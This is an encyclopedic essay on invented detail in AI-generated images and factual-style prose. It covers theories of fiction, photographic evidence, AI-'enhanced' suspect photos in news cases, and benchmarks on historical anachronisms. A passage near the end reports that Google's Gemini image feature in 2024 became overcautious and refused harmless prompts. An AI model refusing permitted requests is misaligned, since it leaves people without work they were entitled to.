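# Invented Detail in AI-Generated Photographs, Historical Reconstructions and Factual-Style Prose

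## What separates a fiction from a false report

Generative AI models produce text, images or other media in response to a written request, usually called a prompt. A prompt specifies very little of the output. Someone who asks for a picture of a crowded street gives the model a subject and perhaps a date, but the picture must also contain particular faces, shop signs and weather. Invented detail is specific content that neither the prompt nor any record of the world supplied. People don't mind it in a cartoon or a fairy tale. It becomes a problem in photorealistic images, which look like something a camera recorded, and in factual-style prose, which has the form of a report, biography, document or history whether or not its content is true, because people ordinarily read both as records.

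Novelists and painters have always made things up, often about real places and people, and hardly anyone calls them liars, but reporters don't have the same freedom. Janet Cooke won a Pulitzer Prize for "Jimmy's World", a story she wrote for the Washington Post in 1980, and later returned it because she had made up much of the story (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fiction*, 2019). Philosophers have argued for decades about what distinguishes an article like Cooke's from a novel.

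### Pretending to assert, and inviting people to imagine

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared the openings of a New York Times report by Eileen Shanahan and Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. The report describes officials rejecting a property-tax idea of President Nixon's, and the novel describes a young lieutenant pottering in a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary meanings, but only Shanahan is making an assertion. She therefore commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it, she must be able to give evidence for it, and it must not be something that she and her readers obviously know already. Readers can fault her on any of these counts. Murdoch makes none of these commitments, so a reader who complained that the lieutenant never existed would have misunderstood the book.

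Searle argues that Murdoch pretends to assert. He means pretending as in charades, where nobody is trying to fool anybody, as opposed to pretending to be Nixon in order to get into the White House. Conventions that writer and reader share suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean. Searle rejects the explanation that Murdoch performs a different act, storytelling, with its own rules, because he holds that the act a sentence performs depends on what the sentence means. If sentences in novels performed a different act, their words would need different meanings, and readers would have to learn a second set of meanings to read fiction.

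Nothing in the wording, therefore, marks a text as fiction. A novelist pretends to report by actually writing the sentences of a report, just as a person pretends to throw a punch by actually moving an arm. The difference between fiction and a report lies in the author's intention and in conventions that the reader has to know. Searle says that fiction would seem to be merely lying to someone who did not know these conventions. Much of the trouble with generated records starts when people copy pictures and paragraphs out of the settings that made the pretence plain.

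Only part of a novel is pretence. Murdoch really refers to Dublin, and Conan Doyle to London. Searle tests what an author has committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made a mistake if Holmes and Watson go from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, but not if no real Dr Watson ever served in Afghanistan. Authors make more of these commitments in naturalistic novels than in science fiction.

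Gregory Currie objected that pretending to assert something is not enough to make fiction, since mimics and ironists do that too. In books published in 1990, he and Kendall Walton focused on what the audience is supposed to do, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes as standard. In *Mimesis as Make-Believe*, Walton treats a fiction as a prop, like the tree stumps that children treat as bears. Any text, doll or painting counts if its function is to have people imagine what it represents. This account is so broad that William Prescott's vivid *History of the Conquest of Peru* may well count as fiction. Currie's definition in *The Nature of Fiction* is narrower. The author must intend the audience to make-believe the content, and to do so because they recognise that intention. If the work is true, it must also be true only by accident, so a writer who records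 real events from memory, even repressed memory, has produced non-fiction.

This disagreement affects whether a model's output counts as fiction. If a model has no communicative intentions of its own, then on Searle's or Currie's account its output is not yet fiction. The person who requests or publishes it has to take the right stance towards it. Walton doesn't require an intention, and he allowed that natural cracks in a rock could serve as a fiction. He would look at a picture's function for the people who use it.

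Friend (2012), in *Fiction as a Genre*, argued that definitions of this kind fail because both fiction and non-fiction contain invention and sincere assertion. Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Mary Barton* opens with a true description of fields near Manchester, which she meant as true and informed readers believe. Tacitus filled his histories of Rome with speeches and battle scenes he had invented, and recounted a general's nightmare. Friend treats fiction and non-fiction as very broad genres. Made-up content is a standard feature of fiction today and a "contra-standard" feature of non-fiction, meaning that it counts against classifying a work as non-fiction but doesn't rule it out. Classification also depends on which category the author intended and how people at the time classified such works. Tacitus's audience knew that historians invented speeches, so he was writing history. James Frey presented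 *A Million Little Pieces* as a true account of drug abuse, and readers, who had no comparable warning about its fabrications, were outraged.

Not everyone accepts this. Currie argued in 2014 that a work with that much invention is fiction, whatever Tacitus thought he was writing, while David Davies and Kathleen Stock classify the histories as non-fiction on theories of their own. Friend's account may also be circular, since it relies on an author's intention to write fiction or non-fiction, which seems to presuppose the distinction. For sorting generated records, her account still looks the most useful, because it explains how the category of a whole work changes what readers expect of its parts. One of her examples is a passage from Simon Winchester's *The Surgeon of Crowthorne* on the thoughts of a deserter from the Union army in 1864. A reader who takes the book for a novel accepts the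 passage without question, while one who knows it is history wonders how Winchester could know. Her account also implies that calling a work fiction does not turn every sentence in it into pretence, so the label does not excuse every false statement in the work.

### What readers bring to a story and what they take away

Sherlock Holmes has a liver, though no story mentions it. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) used possible worlds, the complete ways things could have been, to explain how such things can be true in a story. In some of these worlds, someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact. On his account, whatever is true in all of those that differ least from ours is true in the stories. Readers can therefore assume that the facts of the real world hold wherever the story has not changed them. Holmes lives in the capital of Great Britain because he lives in London, which is the capital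 in the real world. The account leaves open whether his liver is of average size.

Lewis's first version makes too many real-world facts true in a fiction. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, he had them in the Holmes stories too. Worse, Holmes solves "The Speckled Band" by deducing that a snake came down a bell-rope, and if the species Conan Doyle had in mind cannot climb ropes, Holmes bungled the case. Lewis therefore gave a second version, which measures closeness from the beliefs that more or less everyone in the author's community openly shared. This version lets Holmes be right, but it also makes the false beliefs that people of a period took for granted true in its novels, so that in many Victorian novels women are inferior to men. Friend has since defended a simpler assumption, that everything really true is also true in a fiction unless the work excludes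 it. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, argues that Lewis's account can meet the standard objections if developed along lines Lewis later suggested.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, described storytelling as a game in which the teller pretends to pass on information and the audience pretends to learn it. But readers can also learn about the world from a story if they know that the author is well informed and share an understanding with her that she will not depart from the facts on general questions. The same understanding spreads error when she is mistaken or wants to deceive people who rely on it. Lewis added that people store up misleading evidence, so some falsehoods "need only be stated to be believed".

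Friend cites experiments in which a "fiction" label made readers doubt claims about particular characters but not claims about the world in general. Invented detail is therefore probably hardest to catch in the background of a story, where readers assume that somebody looked things up.

### Why a photograph counts as evidence

A news report gets its authority from a person who answers for it, while a photograph gets at least part of its authority from the way a camera works. *Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) claims that photographs are transparent. As *Transparency and Photographic Contact* (2014) summarises the thesis, we literally see through them to whatever the camera was facing. Drawings and paintings are not transparent in this way. A camera records the scene whatever the photographer believes, but a painter puts down what she believes is in front of her, so a painter who hallucinates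 will paint things that are not there.

Edwin Martin objected that footprints and seismograph readings are produced just as mechanically as photographs, yet nobody sees a foot through a footprint. Walton replied in *Looking Again through Photographs*, but *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* notes that the thesis that we literally see things through photographs has not convinced many. *Transparency and Two-Factor Photographic Appreciation* (2016) offers an explanation of the feeling of contact with a photograph's subject that does not depend on the thesis. *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends transparency as more than a metaphor.

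For questions of evidence the weaker claim is enough. A footprint is a trace. It shows that a foot was there because a foot made it, and if the foot had been smaller, so would the print. An ordinary photograph is a trace of its subject at least in that sense, even if Martin is right that nobody sees through it. (The sense covers staged pictures too. A still from a film about a strike is a genuine trace of some actors and a fiction about strikers.)

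A photorealistic generated image looks like a camera's record of the scene it shows, but no light from that scene reached a sensor. If the image shows a street on a particular day, it would have come out the same had the street looked different, except to the extent that the difference appeared in the photographs and texts that developers used for training. Viewers who trust the image because it looks like a photograph are relying on a causal link to the scene that is missing.

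Small details make generated images more misleading. Walton remarked that photographs routinely include the most mundane things, such as "stray chickens, facial warts, clutters of dirty dishes". A chicken is in the photograph because it was in the yard, so a viewer can reasonably take such clutter as a sign that nobody composed the scene. Generated images can include the same clutter, but there it isn't evidence that the scene ever existed.

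### Four questions, and a march in Lawrence

Misinformation is false content that people take as true, whatever its maker intended. Disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. A forger's fake that fools nobody is disinformation but not misinformation. If one viewer believes it and shares it in good faith with others who also believe it, it becomes both. Searle's criterion for fiction is the author's intention, whereas misinformation depends on what the audience believes, so a picture made honestly as fiction can become misinformation without anyone lying.

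Four questions help to tell when that is likely:

- Is the detail invented?
- Does the form present it as a record?
- Does the context mark it as invented?
- Does it bear on a real person or event?

Whether an image contains invented detail does not determine whether it is a false report. A genuine archive photograph printed with the wrong date contains no invented detail, but it is still a false report. A photorealistic image of a dragon looks like a photographic record but does not depict any real event.

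In January 1912, textile workers in Lawrence, Massachusetts, went on strike over a pay cut. Suppose someone asks an image model for a photograph of the strikers marching that month and gets a grainy black-and-white picture showing a crowd in dark coats, snow in the gutters, soldiers along the kerb, and a woman in the front row holding a banner with a legible slogan. The request specified the strikers, the march, the town and the month, while the model added details such as the woman's face, the slogan and each soldier's position. Some of these details may match what happened, but only by luck, as with Currie's accidentally true story. The picture has the form of a record and concerns a real event. All of this stays the same wherever the picture appears, and only the context changes.

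The context of a novel's cover does a fair amount to signal that the picture is fictional. Buyers expect a cover to set a mood, and few would accuse the publisher of lying if they learned that the woman pictured never existed. Legal exceptions for art rest on similar reasoning. But the signal is weaker than it seems, because historical novels sometimes have real archive photographs on their covers, and buyers can't tell which kind of picture they are seeing without a credit line. The background can also mislead, since someone who knows the heroine is made up may still believe that Lawrence strikers carried that slogan.

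A teacher who shows the generated picture in a lesson under the heading "The Lawrence strike, 1912" is making an assertion, so Searle's rules apply in full, including the one about evidence. If a pupil asks who wrote the banner, the teacher has no answer. A caption identifying the picture as generated would partly solve the problem, but pupils still would not know which parts rest on sources. A picture made from a one-line request may rest on none, whereas a reconstruction combines evidence with conjecture about a real past event. The teacher could use the picture honestly by asking pupils to check the coats, the soldiers and the slogan against newspapers of the time.

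Without a novel or a teacher to provide context, someone who sees the picture in an unlabelled post can judge it only by its form, which is that of an archive photograph. The poster may have meant it as a tribute to the strikers, but it is still misinformation for anyone who takes it for a picture from 1912. If the poster knew it was generated and wanted people to believe otherwise, it is also disinformation. If the request had named an invented mill town, some viewers would still have mistaken the picture for a photograph, but they would not have learned anything false about the strike in Lawrence.

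## How image models add details nobody asked for

The model that drew the Lawrence strikers had to supply every visible detail the request left out, because a picture can't leave a face or a hat unspecified the way a sentence can. How a model chooses those details depends on how it generates images and, lately, also on what happens to the request before generation starts.

### From a prompt to one picture

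An image model represents a probability distribution, p(x | prompt), which assigns a probability to every possible picture x given the prompt. Developers train the model on a huge number of captioned pictures, which raises the probability of pictures that resemble those with captions similar to the prompt. The model then samples one picture at random from this distribution. It doesn't compare that picture with what happened in Lawrence, so if most of the strike photographs in its training data show men in flat caps, most of its strikers will wear flat caps too.

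The distribution covers whole pictures, so the details depend on one another. For example, snow in the gutters makes heavy coats more likely. The parts of the picture therefore often fit together, but this consistency reflects regularities in the training data and is not evidence about the march.

Most current generators use diffusion, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, recount in their review of image generators and visual evidence. In training, noise gradually covers a picture while a neural network learns to undo the damage. To generate, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, steered by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture. Autoregressive models instead build the picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence:

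p(x | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) · p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, prompt) · …

Each piece of the image has to fit the prompt and the pieces before it, so a soldier's cap drawn early affects what uniform follows. OpenAI declined to tell reporters which kind of model powers ChatGPT Images 2.0, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. The difference matters little for invented detail, since both kinds of model use sampling.

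*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) shows how much a model's outputs can vary. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT remove a medical mask from one US senator's face 100 times, and a facial recognition system compared each result with a reference photograph on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. A user who asks only once sees one face and has no indication of how much other results would differ.

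### Rewritten prompts and web searches

Some systems put a language model between the user and the image model. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, describe the general arrangement in two steps:

(p̂, I_ref) = π(p; W), then I_gen = G(p̂, I_ref)

An agent takes the user's prompt, searches the web, and passes a refined prompt and reference images to the image generator. Early agents couldn't search. They only reasoned about the prompt and rewrote it, so they were limited to what the models had learned in training.

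Rewriting a prompt moves some of the invention from the picture into the text. If the agent turns "Lawrence strikers marching" into a paragraph about a woman in a wool shawl with a banner demanding bread, the shawl and the banner are invented even though the generator faithfully draws what the paragraph describes. If the product doesn't display the rewritten prompt, p̂, the user can't see where those details came from. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) cites work in which a rewriter calibrated to preferences significantly improved the images, but people can prefer a picture for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

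Search gives the system access to records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about a request and can use live web results before drawing. The model's knowledge ends in December 2025, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) claimed that images that include real-world information had more accurate content, but gave no figures.

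There is decent evidence that retrieval helps. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) found that image models working alone often produced plausible pictures with missing or wrong factual details, and that retrieving and checking references first made the pictures substantially more correct. The benefit probably depends on the subject. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* cites earlier evidence that models handle popular subjects better by relying on their training, while retrieval helps with rare ones.

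Li and colleagues built 500 prompts from July 2026 news about things that had only just appeared, such as a football club's new kit or a redesigned bottle. To make the test hard, they kept only subjects for which at least half of the top image results showed the wrong thing, such as last season's kit. The strongest existing agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference for 51.5% of the prompts, and the agent the researchers trained found one for 67.2%. They scored the finished pictures mainly on whether the object looked right. Commercial image generators with built-in search scored at most 34.9. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1 with its own search and 58.9 with references from the researchers' agent.

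The researchers chose confusing subjects, so these figures don't give an error rate for ordinary requests. The scores also came from an AI model. Still, the large jump from 26.1 to 58.9 suggests that finding the right reference is a bigger obstacle than drawing it. Failed searches introduce a different kind of error, such as showing last season's kit, a real design copied from a real photograph into a picture where it doesn't belong.

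The prompts also show a limit of search. Each one puts the real object into a new scene that the researchers' system made up, so even a perfect answer shows an accurate bottle in a situation that never occurred. For Lawrence, a good search might find the soldiers' actual uniforms and the real mill buildings, but it would not find the face of a marcher whom nobody photographed. The model would still have to invent one.

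So search reduces invention about things that left a record, but it probably makes the remaining invention more believable. Wu and colleagues make the second point about news pictures, where a real street sign or company emblem can appear in an invented incident. They infer this from what the systems can do and from individual cases, and don't measure how much more viewers believe such pictures. One of those cases is an experimental image tool that Google launched inside Google Earth in July 2026 and withdrew within a day, after press tests and coverage showed how misleading reconstructions could spread from a mapping service that people trust.

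### Many sharp faces fit one blurred face

Enhancement means using a model to sharpen, enlarge, colour or repair a real photograph. Because the photograph records an actual scene, the result seems more trustworthy than a picture made from text alone.

A blurred picture can be written as y = D(x), where x is the sharp picture that a perfect camera would have taken and D is whatever degraded it, such as distance, a cheap sensor or heavy compression. The goal of enhancement is to recover x from y, but usually many different x give the same y. If D replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and the average is 100, the originals might have been 90 and 110, or 60 and 140.

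PULSE, a face upscaler that researchers at Duke University published in 2020, could enlarge a face from 16 × 16 pixels to 1024 × 1024, which is 4,096 output pixels for each input pixel. It searched the faces that a generative model could produce for one that would shrink back to the blurred input. In June 2020 a user gave it a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama and got back the face of a white man. This result still met the program's criterion, because the new face shrank down to roughly the same pixels.

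The general rule follows from probability theory. If D is known and adds no randomness, then p(x | y) is proportional to p(x) for every x with D(x) = y, and zero for every other x. The blurred picture y rules out most faces x. The relative probabilities of the remaining faces depend only on p(x), which the model learns from the faces in its training data. Any detail that distinguishes the chosen face from the other candidates is invented.

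General-purpose chatbots are even less constrained by the input photograph. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), a system such as ChatGPT treats the uploaded photograph and the request to improve it as a prompt and creates a new image. PULSE searched for a face that would match the input when shrunk, but a chatbot's image may not match it, so clothing, objects and bystanders can change as well as fine detail.

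Some enhancements draw partly on real information left in the image. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, anlen and Ivens (2026) point out that blurring degrades information without removing all of it. They ran a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial tools and got plausible faces that suggested age, gender and ethnicity, though they were not the children's real faces. They also describe a case from nearly 20 years ago in which a criminal hid his face with a spiral distortion and investigators identified him by reversing it. A spiral mostly moves pixels around, so it can be almost undone. Averaging pixels can't be undone in this way, and an opaque mask removes the covered part of the face altogether.

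To measure what models do with a covered face, Cooper and Farid cut the lower half off 400 portraits, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore all of them and Grok to restore 80, and compared the results with the originals. They also had two of the systems remove medical masks from news photographs of 91 US senators.

| Faces compared | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
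| Celebrity lookalikes | 0.15 |
| Different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |
| Original and lower half restored by Gemini | 0.52 |
| Original and lower half restored by Grok | 0.51 |
| Original and lower half restored by ChatGPT | 0.34 |
| Senator's portrait and mask removed by ChatGPT | 0.41 |
| Senator's portrait and mask removed by Gemini | 0.38 |

The restored faces scored higher than the lookalikes, presumably in part because their upper halves were real, but well below a second photograph of the same person. Differences in pose and lighting between the senators' pictures can't explain that gap, since the same-person pairs had them too. Newer models may guess better, but they will still have to guess the covered half. A score in this middle range is a problem because the face looks enough like a real person to prompt a search, but not enough for the search to identify the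 right person.

### What happened when people "enhanced" suspects

After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, the FBI released grainy pictures of a person in a cap and sunglasses. Users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, for sharper versions. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared one widely shared result with the FBI's picture and found a wristwatch and a bystander in black trousers that were not in the original. The sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, posted the image as a much clearer view of the suspect. The office later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, CBS News reported.

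Police had a 22-year-old man in custody by 12 September. People then compared his mugshot with the face in the Grok image and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man. PolitiFact quotes a TikTok user who carefully compared the mouth, chin and nose and found that none matched, but the face in the Grok image was partly invented.

In Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, and X users asked Grok to show him without his mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions of the result, including one in which the man smiles. The face spread with the name Steve Grove. News organisations soon identified the agent as someone else, but by then at least two unconnected men named Steve Grove were facing public anger, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026).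 One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri and resembled the picture, and Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. Cooper and Farid say a reverse image search on the invented face produced the name. NPR could not establish where the name came from, so that link is less certain than the harm to the two men.

Later that month, agents in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Someone "enhanced" a frame of the grainy footage, producing an image in which one of the agents had no head. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the image on the Senate floor, and his office acknowledged the mistake the next day, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). Some users claimed, based on the same image, that Pretti was holding a weapon, but verified footage showed a phone.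 The broadcaster MS NOW also aired an altered portrait of him. *Computer, Enhance*, a newsletter essay on these cases, lists broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose among the changes.

In February the FBI released doorbell footage of a figure in a ski mask at the Arizona home of Nancy Guthrie, who had disappeared. X users had Grok generate a face for the figure, and one called the result "better than nothing", but it was probably worse than having no face, because the public may suspect anyone who happens to look like the invented one.

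Some police forces have drawn the same conclusion about their own pictures. The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, took down an AI-sharpened image of people it wanted to identify after a break-in at a speedway. Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the sheriff took responsibility and promised to use only unaltered images from then on. Police in League City, Texas, who had used a design program with AI features on a blurry mugshot, told reporters that they had no formal policy and would review their practice, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*.

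These pictures keep appearing. On 27 September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a sharp picture of suspects arrested near the RAF Fairford airbase in England. It found a hidden watermark from OpenAI's tools and concluded that someone had probably made the picture from a blurry photograph. All these cases came to light because somebody checked, so they can't show how often an enhanced face goes unchallenged.

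### Camera flaws and readable lettering

DW identified the Kirk picture partly by its waxy skin and painted-looking colours. Developers are removing such signs. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* quotes OpenAI's claim that Images 2.0 captures "the tiny flaws that add realism" in photographs. In a real photograph, grain comes from the film or sensor and a tilted horizon from whoever held the camera. A generated picture has these flaws only because photographs in the training data had them, so they mislead in the same way as Walton's stray chickens. OpenAI warns in its system card that, without safeguards, the model's "heightened realism" could make deepfakes more convincing.

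Garbled lettering also used to be a sign that a picture was generated. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, who heads Lesan AI, told TechCrunch in 2024 that text takes up a tiny share of a picture's pixels, so diffusion models mostly learned the patterns that cover more pixels. The cap in the Kirk picture still had a gibberish symbol on it. Images 2.0 and its competitors can now render small, readable text in several scripts.

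Readable text adds claims as well as realism. A legible slogan on a banner in the Lawrence picture makes a claim about what the strikers demanded, while a smeared one would show only that somebody carried a banner. Sceptical viewers can look the slogan up, but most people scrolling past won't. Wu and colleagues add that image models that can render text can fabricate not only scenes but also notices, invoices and receipts, which people trust mainly for their wording and layout. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) collected 600 generated images of this kind, in six categories, to test whether AI systems can detect them. Each contains a claim or record and imitates a form that people trust, such as an official notice or a platform screenshot.

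Users can also fix remaining errors, such as a garbled sign or a sixth finger, before publishing an image, because current systems let them change one region over several rounds and keep the rest. Yet people widely shared the Pretti picture with a headless man in it. Wu and colleagues argue that an imperfect image can still mislead when people defer to whoever sent it, and a senator's speech gave the Pretti picture more authority than better rendering could have.

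## What generated pictures of the past get wrong

Historians can check some of the details that an image model invents. Nobody can say whether a marcher in Lawrence had the face a model gave her, but a smartphone in her hand would be an anachronism, meaning an object, style of dress or custom shown in a period where it does not belong.

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) measured how often image models make this and other kinds of error. Their dataset, HistVis, holds 30,000 pictures generated from prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They paired 100 activities with ten periods (the 17th to 21st centuries, plus five decades of the 20th) and had each of three open-source models (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell) generate ten pictures per pair. Most of the activities were things people have always done, such as cooking,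 praying or listening to music, and no prompt named a place, an event or a famous person. Differences between periods should therefore come mostly from what a model associates with each period.

### The past in engravings and monochrome

No prompt asked for a style either. To find out which styles the models chose, the researchers trained a classifier on artworks to tell drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs apart, and counted nearly colourless photographs as monochrome. The classifier was right about 89% of the time on artworks it had not seen. For each model m and period t, they took the share of the most common style s:

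dominance(m, t) = max over s of P_m(s | t)

| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting, 88% | painting, 86% | engraving, 93% |
| 19th century | painting, 58% | painting, 64% | engraving, 61% |
| 1910s | monochrome, 75% | monochrome, 82% | monochrome, 73% |
| 1950s | monochrome, 50% | monochrome, 54% | monochrome, 66% |
| 1990s | colour photograph, 95% | colour photograph, 96% | illustration, 50% |

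(For FLUX.1 in the 1950s, colour photographs came too close to monochrome for a clear winner.)

Image models imitate the pictures that survive from a period, not what people living in it would have seen. A 17th-century street may come out as a cross-hatched engraving, although people at the time saw it in colour, and a scene from the 1910s will probably look like an archive photograph. This isn't a factual error, but it makes the output look like a historical record when nobody asked for one, and viewers could mistake it for a real print or photograph from the period.

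De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried to override Stable Diffusion XL's default style by asking for a "photorealistic" image and telling it to avoid black and white. Engravings still made up 83% of its 17th-century pictures. For the 1910s and 1930s, the model produced fewer monochrome images, but it mostly replaced them with paintings rather than colour photographs.

### Headphones in the 18th century

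To count anachronisms, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o list about nine things per prompt that might wrongly appear in the picture and write a yes/no question about each. For a person listening to music in the 18th century, one question was about headphones and smartphones. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, then answered the questions for each picture, and the researchers used the majority answer.

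Stable Diffusion 3 produced anachronisms most often. About 15% of its pictures of the 17th and 18th centuries contained at least one, and the figure reached 25% for the 1930s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12–13% across the centuries, and Stable Diffusion XL stayed below 5%. The anachronisms included a vacuum cleaner in the 19th century and a laptop in the 1930s. Stable Diffusion 3 did much worse than Stable Diffusion XL, the model it replaced, so a newer model's better-looking pictures are not necessarily more accurate.

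The study scored each kind of object z in two ways:

frequency(z) = pictures in which the checkers found z ÷ all pictures for that model and period

severity(z) = pictures in which the checkers found z ÷ cases in which GPT-4o had suggested z

Modern clothing was the most frequent error, but its severity was low because GPT-4o suggested it for nearly everything. Modern ironing equipment was rare overall because few prompts involve ironing, but it had the maximum severity of 1 in Stable Diffusion 3's 17th-century pictures. The word "ironing" apparently influenced the picture more than the date did. The wording of some prompts also made errors more likely. For example, "a person communicating using a device" is a modern phrase that fits few 17th-century objects.

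These percentages are rough. On a sample of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures, the automatic verdicts matched crowdworkers' verdicts 75% of the time. That much disagreement could easily move a 15% rate several points up or down, so the large gaps between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. The checkers' verdicts differed from one another mainly on clothing and backgrounds, where a costume historian would probably find the most mistakes. The checkers also covered only what GPT-4o had suggested, so they would miss an unexpected error such as a hat from thirty years after the period shown.

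### Seeing the object and missing the mistake

A company or archive might hope to use a second model to screen pictures for such errors. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models do this. The researchers collected historical photographs from eight countries, taken between 1870 and 1929, and had an image model edit each to include one object invented or widely adopted after 1930, such as a drone, a golf cart or a traffic cone. Two annotators had to approve every edited picture, which left 1,600 pairs of original and edited photographs.

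The models then answered yes/no questions, which gave three scores:

- *Object perception*: is there a drone (or whatever the object was) in the picture? A model had to answer correctly for both pictures in a pair.
- *Consistency*: is this scene consistent with, say, France between 1870 and 1919? Again both answers had to be right.
- *Conditional consistency*: of the edited pictures in which the model saw the object, how many did it judge inconsistent with the setting?

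The 18 models averaged 78% on object perception but only 33% on consistency. Most could detect the drone and still accept the scene as 19th-century France. On the conditional score, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81%, GPT-4o 74% and the best open-source model 64%. Llama-3.2-11B was the best at spotting objects for most countries, but it rejected only 23% of the scenes in which it had spotted one. People scored 89% on a smaller set of pairs.

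How often the models rejected a scene depended heavily on the object in it. They detected traffic cones 93% of the time, but then rejected the scene in only 20% of cases. The rejection rate for fighter jets was 63%, presumably because people associate them with a later age.

Park and colleagues tested whether models were rejecting pictures just because they showed signs of editing. When the inserted objects did belong to the period, the four commercial models accepted at least 84% of the pictures in which they saw the object, so editing alone doesn't explain the rejections. The researchers also asked six models to give reasons for their answers on 84 especially hard pairs. The reasons mentioned the inserted object in 94% of correct answers but only 9% of wrong ones. Adding a note that named the object and dated its arrival raised GPT-4o's score on these pairs from 11% to 93% but didn't help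 Llama. Because the note also pointed the model to the object, it is unclear whether GPT-4o had lacked the date or had failed to use it.

This suggests that automatic checks should ask about named objects and supply their dates, because "does this look like 1912?" is a much harder question for these models. HistVis already asked about named objects, which is a point in favour of its method, but someone still has to draw up the list. Every object in AnachroBench is an easy case for anyone who knows the period, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would detect the wrong regiment's cap on a soldier in Lawrence. The commercial models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may well do better.

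### Who appears in the picture

HistVis also covers the people that models put into the past. A face classifier estimated the gender and race of everyone in the pictures, and GPT-4o estimated a "historically plausible" breakdown for each activity and period. For a group d, the overrepresentation is the share in the pictures minus GPT-4o's estimate, whenever that difference is positive:

over(d) = P_pictures(d) − P_GPT-4o(d)

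Compared with what GPT-4o expected, FLUX.1 generally drew too many men, even in cooking scenes, where GPT-4o expected mostly women until the 20th century. In education scenes from the 17th and 18th centuries, FLUX.1 tended to draw women, while GPT-4o expected mostly men. All three models generally overrepresented white people, although the share of other groups rose sharply in some activities, such as farming and religion.

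GPT-4o's estimates are a weak standard for judging the pictures. The prompts name no place, and the researchers told GPT-4o to consider the whole world, so its figure for 18th-century cooks doesn't describe any particular place. They could compare its estimates with historical statistics for only three of the 20 activity categories, and only for gender and continent, so the figures on race remain unchecked. A language model may also share a stereotype with an image model, in which case the measured gap is zero and the stereotype goes unnoticed. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the pictures are accurate, though a large one is a reason to look at them more closely. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call the estimates starting points and no substitute for historical records.

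### The Gemini episode of February 2024

In February 2024 Google launched an image feature in its Gemini chatbot that could draw people. When users asked for historical subjects such as Nazi-era soldiers and Vikings, Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) reported that many people were outraged by these pictures and by an apparent refusal to draw white people. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and an Indian minister said it may have broken his country's IT laws, according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Google disabled the tool on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

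Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for subjects such as football players or a person walking a dog, because its users live all over the world. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that people who ask for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical context, "should absolutely get a response that accurately reflects" the request. He didn't explain how the tuning worked, so his account doesn't show whether the variety came from the image model or from a rewritten prompt.

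He promised extensive testing before Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again. Gemini has since resumed doing so, and it was one of the two systems that Cooper and Farid used to remove the masks from senators' faces.

### Varied people and accurate history

There is a good case for what Google was trying to do. A model without such tuning repeats the mix of people in its training pictures, which isn't neutral because painters and photographers recorded some people far more often than others. Someone in Lagos who asks for a family at dinner in the 1950s can reasonably expect not to get white Americans every time. Variety doesn't make the pictures less accurate here, because the request doesn't specify a group.

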